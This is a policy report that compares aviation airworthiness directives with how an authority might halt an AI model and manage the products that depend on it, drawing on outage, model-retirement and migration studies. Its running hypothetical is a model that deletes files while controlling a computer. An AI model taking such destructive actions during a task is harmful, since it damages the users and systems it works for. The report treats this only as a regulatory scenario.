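The order disrupted some airlines badly that weekend. Jetstar, in Australia, cancelled about 90 flights. Avianca, in Colombia, said the order affected more than 70% of its fleet and stopped selling tickets for travel before December 8. American Airlines first counted about 340 affected aircraft and then reduced the number to 209, which shows that even a company with good records can be unsure on the first day what share of its fleet is affected. But on December 1, Airbus said that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

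| | Geared turbofan discs | A320 flight computer |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | More than 2,600 with the engine, several hundred on the ground at once | About 6,000 |
| Time to fix each | 250 to 300 days by the September 2023 estimate | Two to three hours for most |
| What the fix needs | Engine shop, ultrasonic inspection, often new discs | A copy of older software; new hardware for about 900 |
| Time until nearly all were flying | Still unfinished after three years | About three days |

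Aircraft-days, the number of aircraft on the ground multiplied by the days each is there, are a fairer measure than either column alone. Making 6,000 software changes at three hours each takes 18,000 hours, or 750 aircraft-days. An average of 350 aircraft idle for three years comes to about 380,000 aircraft-days. Even if all 900 aircraft that needed hardware had waited a full week, the computer order would have taken up about 7,000 aircraft-days in all, less than a fiftieth of the engine total.

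The larger order caused the shorter disruption mainly because its replacement part was software that already existed and could be copied without limit. Airlines had flown with this earlier version for years, and once Airbus told them to go back to it, thousands of mechanics could install it at the same time at whatever airports the aircraft had reached. The engine discs came from a few plants, had to go through specialized shops, and were also needed for new aircraft.

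The length of the job also mattered because many short-haul jets stand idle overnight. A mechanic can do three hours of work after the last flight and have the aircraft ready by morning, so an airline with enough staff could comply without cancelling any flights. A two-day repair would run into the next day's schedule and take the aircraft out of service.

Software faults can be slow to fix. Airbus could fix this one quickly because it had a good earlier version to return to. If radiation had affected every version, engineers would have had to write and test a new one while thousands of aircraft waited. The 900 older aircraft also had a software problem, in a sense, but they needed replacement hardware.

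### How the FAA counts the cost

Every American directive includes an estimate of what it will cost. The formula in the FAA's draft manual is simple:

Total cost = number of US-registered aircraft × (work hours × labor rate + parts)

The labor rate includes overheads as well as wages. In an older directive on a cockpit glareshield and some electrical equipment, the FAA counted 38 airplanes, each needing 21 hours of work at $60 an hour and $6,000 in parts. That is $7,260 per airplane, including $1,260 in labor, or $275,880 for the fleet.

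If a directive requires repeated inspections, the FAA's cost estimate covers only one round. PolicyRisk's *Rolls-Royce Engines Get Frequent Crack Checks Ordered* summarizes a 2026 directive on the Trent 7000 engine that the FAA estimated would cost $25,500, or three hours of labor at $85 an hour for each of 100 engines. Operators pay that again for each later round.

For repairs that depend on what an inspection finds, the FAA gives a cost per product but no total, because it doesn't know how many products will need them. In one directive, it estimated $1,440 for the basic work on each of 157 products, or $226,080 in total, and $19,696 for each follow-on repair. If one product in ten needed the repair, the total would be more than double the published figure.

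The manual then tells drafters not to count costs that arise from an operator's maintenance scheduling, or costs that operators might pass on to others. Drafters also ignore warranties, so the published figure can be higher than what owners pay. The formula leaves out nearly everything that made the geared turbofan expensive for airlines, including leased aircraft, cancelled flights and lost fares. Airlines such as IndiGo, Wizz Air and Air New Zealand would be missing in any case, because their aircraft aren't on the US register.

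The formula also has no term for the deadline, so the same hours and parts produce the same total whether operators have a week or five years. An old directive on the Boeing 757 required a modification to strengthen the structure that holds the engines to the wings. The work took about 800 hours per airplane, at $65 an hour, on 278 US-registered airplanes. When the FAA shortened the deadline for some of the work, it wrote that the change would add "no additional costs". Ten mechanics on eight-hour shifts would need ten days to do 800 hours of work. An airline that had planned to do it during a long scheduled overhaul, and now had to bring the airplane in early, would lose up to ten days of flying, and the FAA's estimate included nothing for that loss.

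### Should the published figure include the cascade?

The manual's main reason for a narrow formula is that readers should be able to see how the agency reached its total. Anyone can check 38 times $7,260. Scheduling costs differ between airlines and depend on data that only the airlines have. An airline that dislikes a directive also has a reason to exaggerate them. Engineers in an emergency have little time to argue about lost fares.

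Counting everything could also make the total too high. When Pratt & Whitney compensates an airline for an idle jet, the loss moves from one company to the other, and adding up both companies' claims would count it twice. In answers to comments on older directives, the FAA argued that careful operators would do the work even without an order, so attributing the whole cost to the directive was unrealistic. The August 2023 engine removals give this argument some support.

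Part 39 requires two findings, and neither involves cost. A disc that may burst is unsafe whether the repair costs $1,000 or $1 billion, and a large official estimate could pressure the agency to wait.

That last argument holds for the question of whether to act, but the FAA also has to choose a remedy and a deadline, and the missing costs matter a great deal to those choices. Two repair plans with the same labor hours and parts would appear equally expensive, even if one could be done overnight and the other would force an airline to cancel its flights for a month. The total may also omit the losses of the people hurt most. A passenger whose only flight is canceled is neither an aircraft owner nor a party to any compensation deal.

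The omission is less serious than it looks, because the FAA knows about the burdens that its published figure leaves out. Its engineers consider the supply of parts when they set a grace period, and airlines can describe their scheduling problems in public comments. In its circular on managing directives, the FAA also advises operators to check early whether a directive needs parts with long lead times or will affect future inspections.

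For work that fits into scheduled maintenance, like the V2500 blade replacement, the formula is probably close to the true cost. It fails when the work can't wait for a scheduled visit, which is also when an estimate would be most useful. It might be better to keep the formula and add a separate range for aircraft-days out of service, with the assumed repair time and number of spares next to it. The range would often be wrong, as RTX's was in July 2023, but readers could see that it assumed a repair time of 60 days and would know what to revise when that figure rose to 300.

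The number of products that contain a part is usually the easiest number to get when estimating the effect of a halt, in aviation or AI, but an error in the repair or replacement time can distort the estimate far more. Doubling either number has the same effect in the basic sum, but repair times vary much more widely than product counts. About twice as many aircraft had the A320 computer as had the geared turbofan, while the engine repair took some 2,400 times as long as the software change. For an AI model, the replacement time is however long each firm needs to put another model into its product and test it. An authority should ask firms for that time before it announces how many products its order will stop.

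## Estimating which AI products would stop and which would switch models

Firms need very different amounts of time to replace a halted model. Some have a second model connected and ready, others have to test a replacement first, and a few need a regulator's permission to use it. An authority can estimate the knock-on effects of a halt by sorting products into these groups and working out how many days each group will lose.

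### Four kinds of downstream product

| Kind of product | What has to happen | Likely time out of service | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches automatically | Software redirects requests to another model | Seconds to hours | A writing assistant with two suppliers |
| Needs retesting | The maker adjusts its instructions and checks the new answers | Days to weeks | A program that drafts a hospital's replies to patients |
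| Needs approval | A regulator reviews the change | Months | Cleared medical software |
| Has no substitute | Nothing, until the authority lifts the order | As long as the halt lasts | A service built on a specially trained copy of the halted model |

A firm with a second model connected can't always use it straight away. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests that a financial firm use as its fallback the model from another provider that scores next best on the abilities the firm needs. But this would first require operational, security, legal and risk reviews. If a bank hasn't done those reviews, its product belongs with those that need retesting, even if its engineers could redirect the requests in a minute.

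Some products have no substitute model because their users are attached to the current one. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examines Keep4o, a movement of people who objected to losing OpenAI's GPT-4o. It argues that habits people build around one model may not carry over to a replacement that does the same things. A companion app could therefore lose its customers after switching models, even if the app still works.

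### An example with 1,000 products

Suppose 1,000 products use a model that an authority halts. A product-day is one product out of service for one day.

| Products | Days out of service | Product-days lost |
|---|---|---|
| 600 that switch at once | 0 | 0 |
| 300 that need retesting | 14 | 4,200 |
| 100 that need approval | 180 | 18,000 |
| Total: 1,000 | | 22,200 |

The 100 slowest products cause 81% of the loss. If an authority mistakenly put just 25 products that need 180 days in the 14-day group, it would underestimate the total loss by 4,150 product-days, nearly as much as the whole 14-day group loses. It should therefore get a complete list of the slow products, perhaps from the agencies that regulate them, and survey only a sample of the rest.

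All of these products have a substitute. Ten products without one would add 3,650 product-days to the total if the halt lasted a year. The total gives the same weight to a product with 50 users as to one with 5 million, so an authority may want to count user-days as well.

The estimate assumes that the substitute has enough capacity. If its provider has room for only 300 of the 600 quick switchers at first and can add ten products a day after that, the other 300 have to wait. The 300 products in testing later join the same queue, and the last one switches after 60 days. Together these 600 products lose 18,300 product-days instead of 4,200, and the total rises from 22,200 to 36,300.

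To detect this problem, an authority would have to ask every firm which model it would switch to, then add up the demand on each substitute. Hundreds of firms may truthfully name the same second model without knowing about one another, so no single firm's answer would reveal the problem. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which is about British finance, points out that when many firms rely on the same few models, no firm can see the shared dependence from its own position.

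The example also assumes that the substitute is safe. If it has the same flaw, the products still lose 22,200 product-days, but the halt achieves much less because it protects people only while products are switched off. Without a halt, the 1,000 products would run a flawed model for 180,000 product-days over 180 days. With the halt, 600 of them run another flawed model from the first day and 300 do so after two weeks, for a total of 157,800 product-days. The difference is the 22,200 product-days lost.

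### How many products depend on one model?

Nobody has a register of which products use which model, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched the web for public documents about 36 large model providers and used a language model to extract the business relationships described in them. They found more than 13,000 documents from November 2022 to October 2026. Among 1,204 companies with ties involving AI models, the best-connected tenth had about 85% of the ties. By a standard index of concentration, the ties are as concentrated as if 28 companies shared them equally.

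These ties are public mentions, so a small, publicly announced pilot counts as much as a contract for a billion requests. Cen and colleagues think weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration. They also count 924 organizations within two supply steps downstream of Anthropic. That is a poor estimate of how many would stop if Claude did, because a customer of Anthropic's customer may be buying something unrelated to Claude.

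A few developers receive most of the money large companies spend on language models, but they are more evenly matched than before. Anthropic had 40% of that spending in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, according to industry surveys that *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites. In 2023, OpenAI had 50%. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculates that the concentration index for the market in running language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. A monopoly scores 10,000 on that index, so the fall is equivalent to going from about two equal competitors to about five.

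Cen and colleagues conclude instead that concentration is rising. Two of their measures support this, but a third suggests the opposite, because the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same index has also gone up. The disagreement may not matter much for a halt order, since each of these companies sells several models. An order against one version of Claude would affect only part of Anthropic's 40%.

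Many open-weight models descend from a small number of originals. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) examined 3,859 open-source applications that directly used 2,975 models, 2,059 of which appeared in only one application each. But in the wider family tree, 98,436 models, or 90% of the total, descended from 161 originals. If a flaw in an original survives further training, a halt might have to cover thousands of descendants with different names.

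Many firms also appear to use several models already. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that this was common among apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from many companies. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) on the same marketplace, found that no single model dominated. But firms often join OpenRouter because they want to switch easily, and a firm with one contract and one model would be missing from both studies.

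### What stopped during outages

On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok chatbot all failed. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that outages are common but rarely hit all three services at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), the failure at Anthropic affected its website, its coding tool and the connection through which other companies' products reach Claude. A routing error kept some people out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool for about 34 minutes, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

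SpaceXAI reported an outage at its Memphis computing center and apologized to affected "compute partners". OpenAI blamed a routing error, and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. No public information confirmed a common cause.

*Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that US users filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT during the outage. That figure shows how many people noticed and complained, which is of little help in estimating how many downstream products stopped. The outage was also too short to test whether firms could switch to another model, since most could wait for service to return.

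It did show that a fallback can fail at the same time as the model it is supposed to replace. Similarly, in November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, cut off some users of both ChatGPT and Claude. A halt order wouldn't damage the substitute's computers, but the sudden extra demand could overload them.

### What happened when developers retired old models

Developers regularly retire old models, and products that still use them then stop working. These retirements are probably the closest existing parallel to a halt order. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, a site where programmers store code, for changes that moved a program off a model or service that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was retiring. Of the 5,139 changes that Kim matched to official announcements, 3,933 concerned a model or service already shut down. Many of the matches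 weren't real migrations, so two people checked a sample of 300, and Kim used the results to adjust the main estimates.

An estimated 82% of the migrations came after the shutdown date. Of these late migrations, 9% came within a week of that date, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. If the makers of the 900 unregulated products in the example were as slow as the late migrators, the slowest 405 products would each be down for more than 90 days, and those products alone would lose over 36,000 product-days.

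That is probably too pessimistic for commercial products. The checkers classed only 40% of the late changes as repairs to something in use. In another 45%, the programmer described a planned change and mentioned no breakage. Some of the programs may have had no users at the time, whereas a company with paying customers would hear about a failure quickly. But the study couldn't count programs that nobody ever fixed.

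The programming was usually easy. In 94% of migrations the programmer had to edit source code, usually because it contained the model's name. But a typical program that just sent instructions to a model needed only six new lines. Programs that let the model use tools needed 63, and those with their own specially trained version of the model needed 693. Some programmers may not have noticed the failure because their programs hid it, as when one that identified dog breeds began answering "Golden Retriever" every time.

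About 3% of the programs already had software for sending requests to different models. These programs needed less work than others of similar complexity, but 70% of their migrations were still late, compared with 72% for programs without this software. A firm's statement that it "supports several models" is therefore weak evidence that its product will switch by itself. The authority could ask when the firm last tested its product with its main model turned off.

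The length of notice made a large difference. Anthropic gave between 60 and 114 days' notice, and 89% of migrations away from its models were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots, and 13% of migrations were late. An emergency halt might give no notice, so the share of late migrations could be even higher than 89%.

Retirements are easier than halts in one way, because the developer normally has a newer model ready. Only 8% of the migrations that Kim studied went to a different provider. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports a similar pattern in its surveys of large companies, where 11% of teams changed provider in a year and 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Firms could still upgrade this way if an order halted only one version. If the authority also halted the developer's related models, many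 firms would have to switch providers for the first time.

### How much a new model changes the answers

A better model can still be worse at something a particular product needs. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked each of three successive OpenAI models 900 test questions, 50 times per question. They counted performance on a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

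Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on olympiad mathematics rose 7.3 points, but results got reliably worse on 6% of the questions. On a test of following instructions, the average rose 1.9 points, but results got worse on 8.3% of the questions. The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the average on that test by 3.9 points, though almost all of this loss disappeared when the graders ignored small formatting errors. A person might ignore those errors too, but a program that expects an exact format may crash.

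It is hard to predict which answers will get worse when a product switches models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in the old model's answer, and found that the best one depended on the kind of task. A firm therefore can't safely test only the questions that look risky.

Verint, which makes customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a product that handles 5.3 million chats a month. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested 11 possible replacements that had already passed Verint's checks on privacy, bias, licensing and cost. Both of OpenAI's open-weight models failed because they couldn't keep to the required output format. Three others weren't clearly more accurate than the old model, and one was too slow.

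Of the five remaining models, only Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was available in every non-US region the team listed. It couldn't process files, so Verint chose an Amazon model to handle them. On Verint's own test questions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher than the old model's, with a 90% interval of 4 to 16 points.

Tursio's program for searching company databases at first did slightly worse on newer models, according to *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025). With its old instructions, the program passed 100% of its tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. New instructions brought the GPT-4.1 score back to 100%. Other evidence also suggests that instructions transfer fairly well between models. In a reasoning test with 11 models, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that using instructions tuned for a different model lowered accuracy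 by 1.4% on average.

Verint and Tursio were replacing old models with newer ones, but an authority is more likely to halt one of the most capable models, and then the substitute may be weaker. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave seven models 45 difficult programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38. None of the other six solved more than 27, although the comparison didn't include the best models from OpenAI and Google. A product that depends on this kind of work might have no adequate substitute even if another model is available.

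Changing the model changed whether a task passed or failed on a median of 26% of these tasks, while running the same model again changed the outcome on 13%. A firm therefore needs to know how much its old model's answers varied between runs before it can tell what the new model has changed. After an immediate halt, it can't run the old model and has to rely on whatever answers it saved.

Saved answers are less useful for agents, which take a series of actions on their own. A new model may take a different step early on, and the old record doesn't include what would have happened next. *The Replay Gap* (2026) restarted programming agents partway through their tasks. Changing the model changed the final result five times, across three tasks, while 359 restarts with the same model changed none. The old records would not have revealed any of the five changes. The difficulty seems real, though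 the numbers are small.

When an agent switches models in the middle of a long job, the new model also inherits the old one's work. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), stronger models did worse after taking over from a small model than they did working alone, while the small model did better after taking over from a stronger one than it did alone. Replacing the inherited history with a summary moved most of the new model's behavior back toward normal. An automatic switch could therefore be riskier for an agent in the middle of a project than for a chatbot between conversations.

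### Medical devices and other products that need approval

Some companies can't switch models whenever they like. In the United States, many medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows the Food and Drug Administration that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company needs a new clearance before it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Replacing the model that produces the device's medical findings would probably require one.

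The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time it spends waiting for the company's answers. It aims for 30 days for some changes to a company's own device, where reviewers can rely on well-established tests. If a company needs 60 days to test a new model on old patient records and 30 to prepare its application, an ordinary review would bring the total to 180 days, as in the example.

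A company can shorten this by planning ahead. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The plan describes future changes, how the company will make and test them, and what risks they carry. The company can make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan.

A plan for a halt would have to name a substitute model and set the tests it must pass. In guidance finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks for specific changes that a company can test, so it is unlikely to permit a switch to "any better model". A named substitute may also be out of date by the time the company needs it. Verint's models, for example, reach the end of their life about once a year.

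Even so, such plans could greatly reduce the disruption from a halt. If half the 100 regulated products in the example had one and could switch in 30 days, the total would fall from 22,200 product-days to 14,700. That would save more than eliminating all the testing time for the 300 products that need only retesting. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems. Once those rules apply, a company won't need a new assessment for changes it planned and documented in its first assessment.

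The program that drafts a hospital's replies to patients may not be a medical device, since a doctor corrects each draft. Its maker could then change models without asking the FDA, but the hospital might still insist on its own tests. The authority should check what each hospital product does before assuming it needs 180 days.

### What happens when many organizations rely on one model

A shared model can cause harm even when it never stops. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied a mathematical model of organizations, such as employers, that choose from the same pool of candidates. If all the employers use one algorithm, the overall quality of their choices can fall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than any one employer's own judgment. The second employer to choose gets the algorithm's second choice, but its own independent assessment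 of the remaining candidates can be worth more.

A shared model can also reject the same person at every company that uses it. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of good applicants, independently, all five will refuse the same good applicant about once in 3,000 cases. If they all adopt one model that wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants, all five will refuse the same one in ten.

Real products share less than this. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made decision-makers' outcomes more similar, with the same people losing out repeatedly. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects that depended on how each user adapted it.

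Later writers disagree about how much this matters. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) treats shared models as bottlenecks that can close off many of a person's opportunities at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using one algorithm makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and argues that concern for people's agency can favor either one algorithm or several.

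For a halt, it matters more whether different models make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that models that seem independent may share weaknesses because they process information in similar ways.

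### Is a halt worthwhile if everyone can switch?

Easy switching is an argument for halting a model early. If most products can switch models within two weeks, a mistaken halt does limited damage, so the authority doesn't need to wait for conclusive evidence. The A320 computer order was tolerable for the same reason. This argument works well when only one model has the flaw, such as a fault its developer introduced in the last round of training.

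But easy switching undermines a halt if other models have the same flaw. Users might even end up worse off, with a substitute that nobody has examined as closely as the halted model. The evidence on shared errors makes a shared flaw a serious possibility, but it comes mostly from test questions, and two models that get the same question wrong won't necessarily both help someone make a pathogen.

An authority can check this by testing the likely substitutes before it issues the order. Suppose the halted model misreads 8 drug doses in every 1,000. If 60% of the products moved to a substitute that also misreads 8 and 40% to one that misreads 1, the average would fall to 5.2. The authority could then weigh preventing about a third of the errors against the 22,200 product-days that would be lost. The order would prevent far more errors if the authority also told firms which substitute to avoid.

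An average across products is misleading when the danger is deliberate misuse. Someone who wants to make a pathogen has no customers to reassure and no tests to run, so they can switch models sooner than almost any company. They will also look for whichever model is easiest to get help from. If an equally capable model with the same weakness stays available, the halt may barely slow them down, even if every legitimate product switches to a safer one.

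## Granting exceptions, accepting substitutes and lifting the order

Any order that binds thousands of users will apply to some who can't comply in time and others who have already dealt with the danger. The FAA can let such operators keep flying in several ways, and it has separate procedures for changing or ending a directive. It used nearly all of these options when 5G phone signals threatened to interfere with the instruments that airplanes use to land in fog.

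### The ways out of a directive

The narrowest exception is a special flight permit, which allows an aircraft to fly to a repair base. Under the FAA's draft manual, permits are available for every directive unless the directive limits or prohibits them.

An approved alternative method of compliance (AMOC) lets the aircraft stay in normal service. Operators who did the required work before the directive came out usually get credit for it through the words "unless already done". The FAA can limit this credit to recent work, such as an inspection within the last 50 flight hours, if an older inspection would prove little.

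The FAA labels many directives "interim action", meaning it may issue more rules once there is a better fix or more data, but the label sets no date. A terminating action is the permanent fix that ends repeated inspections or operating limits. The FAA makes it compulsory when inspections can't be trusted, for example because damage grows unpredictably or mechanics can't easily reach it. Otherwise the operator can keep inspecting instead.

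A terminating action ends a directive's recurring requirements for one aircraft, but the directive stays in force for the rest. The FAA changes the substance of a directive by replacing it with a new one. It can end a directive only by amending its regulations, normally after asking for public comment, and it can't do so merely because every owner has complied.

Replacing a directive can also cancel exceptions granted under it. An alternative method of compliance (AMOC) approved under the old directive remains valid only if the new one provides for it. Otherwise, an operator who relied on the AMOC may have to apply again, even though nothing about the aircraft has changed.

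### When the required action is impossible

If a directive requires operators to inspect a pump, an operator that has already replaced it with a different kind has nothing to inspect. The operator must still request an alternative method of compliance (AMOC), according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Legal Interpretation* (2016). Removing a part doesn't necessarily remove the danger, and the request lets the agency check the replacement.

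Many commenters objected to this answer and to another in the same document. The FAA held that operators must keep a required modification in place, while some commenters argued that a directive stops applying once the work is done. Under the FAA's reading, mechanics can do ordinary maintenance on the modified part, but the operator needs approval to change the modification itself.

A halt order for an AI model should copy that second answer. Otherwise, a firm that installed a fixed model could return to the old version a week later, or unintentionally undo the fix by training the new model further.

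The first answer fits AI less well. In the earlier example of 1,000 products, 600 switched to another model immediately. If all 600 firms had to apply for approval, the authority would spend its first weeks on products that no longer used the halted model. A short report naming the replacement should be enough, unless the replacement is a related model or one the authority suspects of the same fault. But a firm should have to apply if it has altered the halted model and finds that the required fix won't work on its copy.

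### Why 5G signals affected nearly every airliner

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by sending a signal to the ground and detecting the reflection. It uses frequencies from 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz. In March 2020 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened the band from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz to 5G and similar services. The reflection is faint, so a strong signal in a nearby band can drown it out. The altimeter may then show no height or, worse, a wrong one. Automatic landing systems raise the nose and reduce power based on that height, and the pilots may not notice an error in time.

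The FAA responded in December 2021 with *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2021), which covered all airplanes in those categories that had a radio altimeter, including an estimated 6,834 on the US register. The directive introduced its list of 19 companies with the words "including, but not limited to". A second directive covered helicopters.

The FAA restricted every airplane with an altimeter because an industry task force had found a major risk of harmful interference on all types of civil aircraft, and nobody had shown the agency that any altimeter was immune. The FAA left it to applicants to prove that particular airplanes were safe.

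Under the restriction, airplanes could keep flying but couldn't make certain low-visibility landings at airports that the FAA named in notices to pilots. As phone companies switched on new towers, the agency could add airports without rewriting the directive. The FAA put the cost at $85 per airplane, for an hour spent revising the flight manual. It acknowledged possible other costs, such as those from diverted flights, but considered them too uncertain to estimate.

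### How approvals returned most airplanes to normal landings

The aviation industry developed a standard method for estimating whether an altimeter, as installed on a particular airplane, could tolerate the expected 5G signals. The FAA accepted this method as support for AMOC requests, according to its *Demonstration of Radio Altimeter Tolerant Aircraft* (2023). It could then approve combinations of altimeter, airplane model and runway instead of examining thousands of airplanes individually.

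On January 16, 2022, three days before the new 5G service began, the FAA approved two widely used altimeter models. That cleared about 45% of the US commercial fleet for low-visibility landings at many of the affected airports. The figure reached 78% by January 20, and AINonline's *faa continues clear 5g aircraft backlog* (2022) put it at 90% by January 28. That week the FAA issued a separate directive on the Boeing 737 MAX because interference could also affect the distance it needs for takeoff and landing.

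Approvals depended partly on companies outside aviation continuing to cooperate. For a year and a half, the phone companies transmitted below the power their licenses allowed and told the FAA where their towers were. The agency used this information to produce monthly lists of cleared runways.

That arrangement was about to change when the FAA replaced the directive in May 2023. The companies planned to raise their transmission power after June 30, and 19 more were about to start transmitting without any agreement to share tower locations. The replacement, *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2023), called the monthly lists "untenable" beyond June 30.

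The new directive divided airplanes by whether they met a defined standard of tolerance to 5G signals. Airplanes that met it could make low-visibility landings anywhere in the 48 contiguous states. The directive barred the others from making these landings after June 30, 2023, and barred US airlines from using them for airline service in those states starting February 1, 2024.

Airlines and manufacturers asked for extensions of three months to two years. The FAA refused because it didn't control when the phone companies would raise their signal power. It expected about 164 airliners to be at risk of missing the 2024 deadline because they had old altimeters their manufacturers no longer supported. The owners would have to buy newer altimeters or retire the airplanes from airline service.

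In May 2023, about 58% of some 10,700 US and foreign airplanes had the altimeter upgrade, according to *FAA Finalizes Deadlines for Airlines to Retrofit Airplane Altimeters* by AAAE, a trade group for airport executives. The FAA expected 87% of the domestic fleet to have it by July 1, an estimate AAAE considered optimistic.

| Rule | What it restricts or requires | What happened to earlier approvals |
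|---|---|---|
| December 2021 directive | No low-visibility landings at airports named in notices | There were none |
| May 2023 directive | The same limits throughout the contiguous states for airplanes not shown to be tolerant | Valid only for the temporary limits that ended on June 30, 2023; operators then needed data showing that they met the new standard |
| Directive effective July 1, 2026 | Similar limits in Canadian airspace | Airplanes accepted as tolerant under the 2023 directive still count |
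| Regulation signed July 24, 2026 | Better altimeters by December 30, 2030 for most airlines and by October 31, 2034 for other aircraft that have altimeters | Approvals under the 2023 standard won't be enough after the first deadline |

The Canadian limits come from the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2026). The last row describes the FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026), which the agency issued because the FCC is opening frequencies even closer to those altimeters use. Altimeters that meet this newest standard will also satisfy the current directives. After 2034, the FAA may remove the directives as obsolete.

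The 2026 regulation is an ordinary operating rule, not an airworthiness directive, so it lacks part 39's standing exceptions. Cathay Pacific asked whether an old airplane could make one last flight to the United States for retirement without a new altimeter. The FAA replied that special flight permits generally don't excuse an aircraft from an operating rule. But it had added a separate power to authorize exceptions in "rare circumstances", which might cover such a flight. An AI halt order issued under improvised powers would also lack part 39's exceptions, so its drafter would have to write them in.

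### Is a fix proven on the part proven for every aircraft?

Many airlines and manufacturers wanted the FAA to publish a list of tolerant altimeters by part number. The FAA declined because tolerance also depends on the installation, which varies from airplane to airplane. Instead, it published curves showing how strong a signal the system had to withstand. An operator could meet the standard by keeping its existing altimeter, adding a filter or installing a new unit.

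The agency also refused to speed up approval by treating every upgrade as a minor design change. A filter that blocks 5G signals might also affect how well the altimeter measures height.

Under the 2026 regulation, replacing the altimeter can count as a minor change to the aircraft if the supplier shows that the modification made to resist interference has no appreciable effect on anything else. If the installation is also within the conditions the supplier has defined, nobody has to prove its tolerance to interference again on that aircraft. Installations outside those conditions need more evidence. If the modification does affect other performance, someone must assess the consequences for the aircraft.

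This would be a sensible rule for AI models too. In the earlier example, a model deletes files when it controls a computer. Suppose its developer retrains it and tests the new version in English with 20 common tools. A firm whose product uses only those tools, in English, could move to the new version without proving the fix again. A firm that has connected the model to its own software for managing hospital servers would have to repeat the tests with that software. A firm that has trained the model further would have to repeat them on its own version.

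The retrained model might also perform worse in other ways, such as breaking the output format that a product expects. The product's maker has to check for this, and a medical product may need a regulator's approval as well. A firm may have reason to wait for these steps, but the authority needn't keep the order in force for everyone else.

### Four clauses for an AI halt order

The clauses below continue the example of the file-deleting model. The time limits are only illustrative.

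The first is a wind-down period, which is the counterpart of a flight to a repair base:

> For 72 hours after this order takes effect, a firm may run the model to stop unfinished work safely, export users' data and record answers for testing a replacement. The firm may not start new tasks or let the model delete files.

This permission should be automatic because thousands of firms would need it on the same day. The authority would leave it out of the order if even brief access were too dangerous, just as the FAA can prohibit special flight permits.

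The second clause covers services that people can't safely do without:

> The authority may allow a named service to keep using the model for up to 30 days if stopping would endanger life, no adequate substitute is ready, and the service has controls against the danger. The authority must publish the conditions and its reasons.

The 2026 altimeter regulation is a useful precedent for setting conditions on exceptions. Under it, even an operator with special authorization can't make the low-visibility landings for which the altimeter matters most. A hospital might likewise keep using the model to read records but not to change them.

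An AMOC becomes an approved safeguard:

A firm may resume a prohibited use with a safeguard that the authority has approved. Any firm whose product meets the conditions of the approval may use the safeguard after notifying the authority.

For the file-deleting model, the safeguard could be to let it work only on copies until a person has checked the result. The second sentence is meant to ensure that once one applicant has proved a safeguard works, others with the same arrangement don't need to prove it again, as approvals by altimeter model did for airlines.

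The last clause defines the fix:

> The restrictions on a product end when it runs a version of the model that has passed the tests in the annex and stays within the conditions those tests covered. The firm may not return to an earlier version or undo the fix.

The annex should set a numerical limit on failures. If the authority will accept one wrongful deletion in 10,000 tasks, for example, a tester who runs 30,000 typical tasks and finds none can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below that limit. With only 1,000 clean tasks, the tester could rule out only rates above about 1 in 330. This method doesn't work for deliberate misuse, because users will look for the one request that succeeds. For misuse, the annex would have to specify how long expert testers must try to defeat the fix and what access to the model they must have.

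| Clause | Who applies | Evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind-down | Nobody; each firm keeps a log | None in advance | The authority, when it writes the order |
| Critical service | The organization that runs the service | Harm from stopping, failed attempts to find a substitute, and controls against the danger | The halting authority, after the service's own regulator confirms the harm |
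| Approved safeguard | The developer, a cloud company or a product maker | Results of a standard test, repeated by an outside tester | The halting authority's technical staff |
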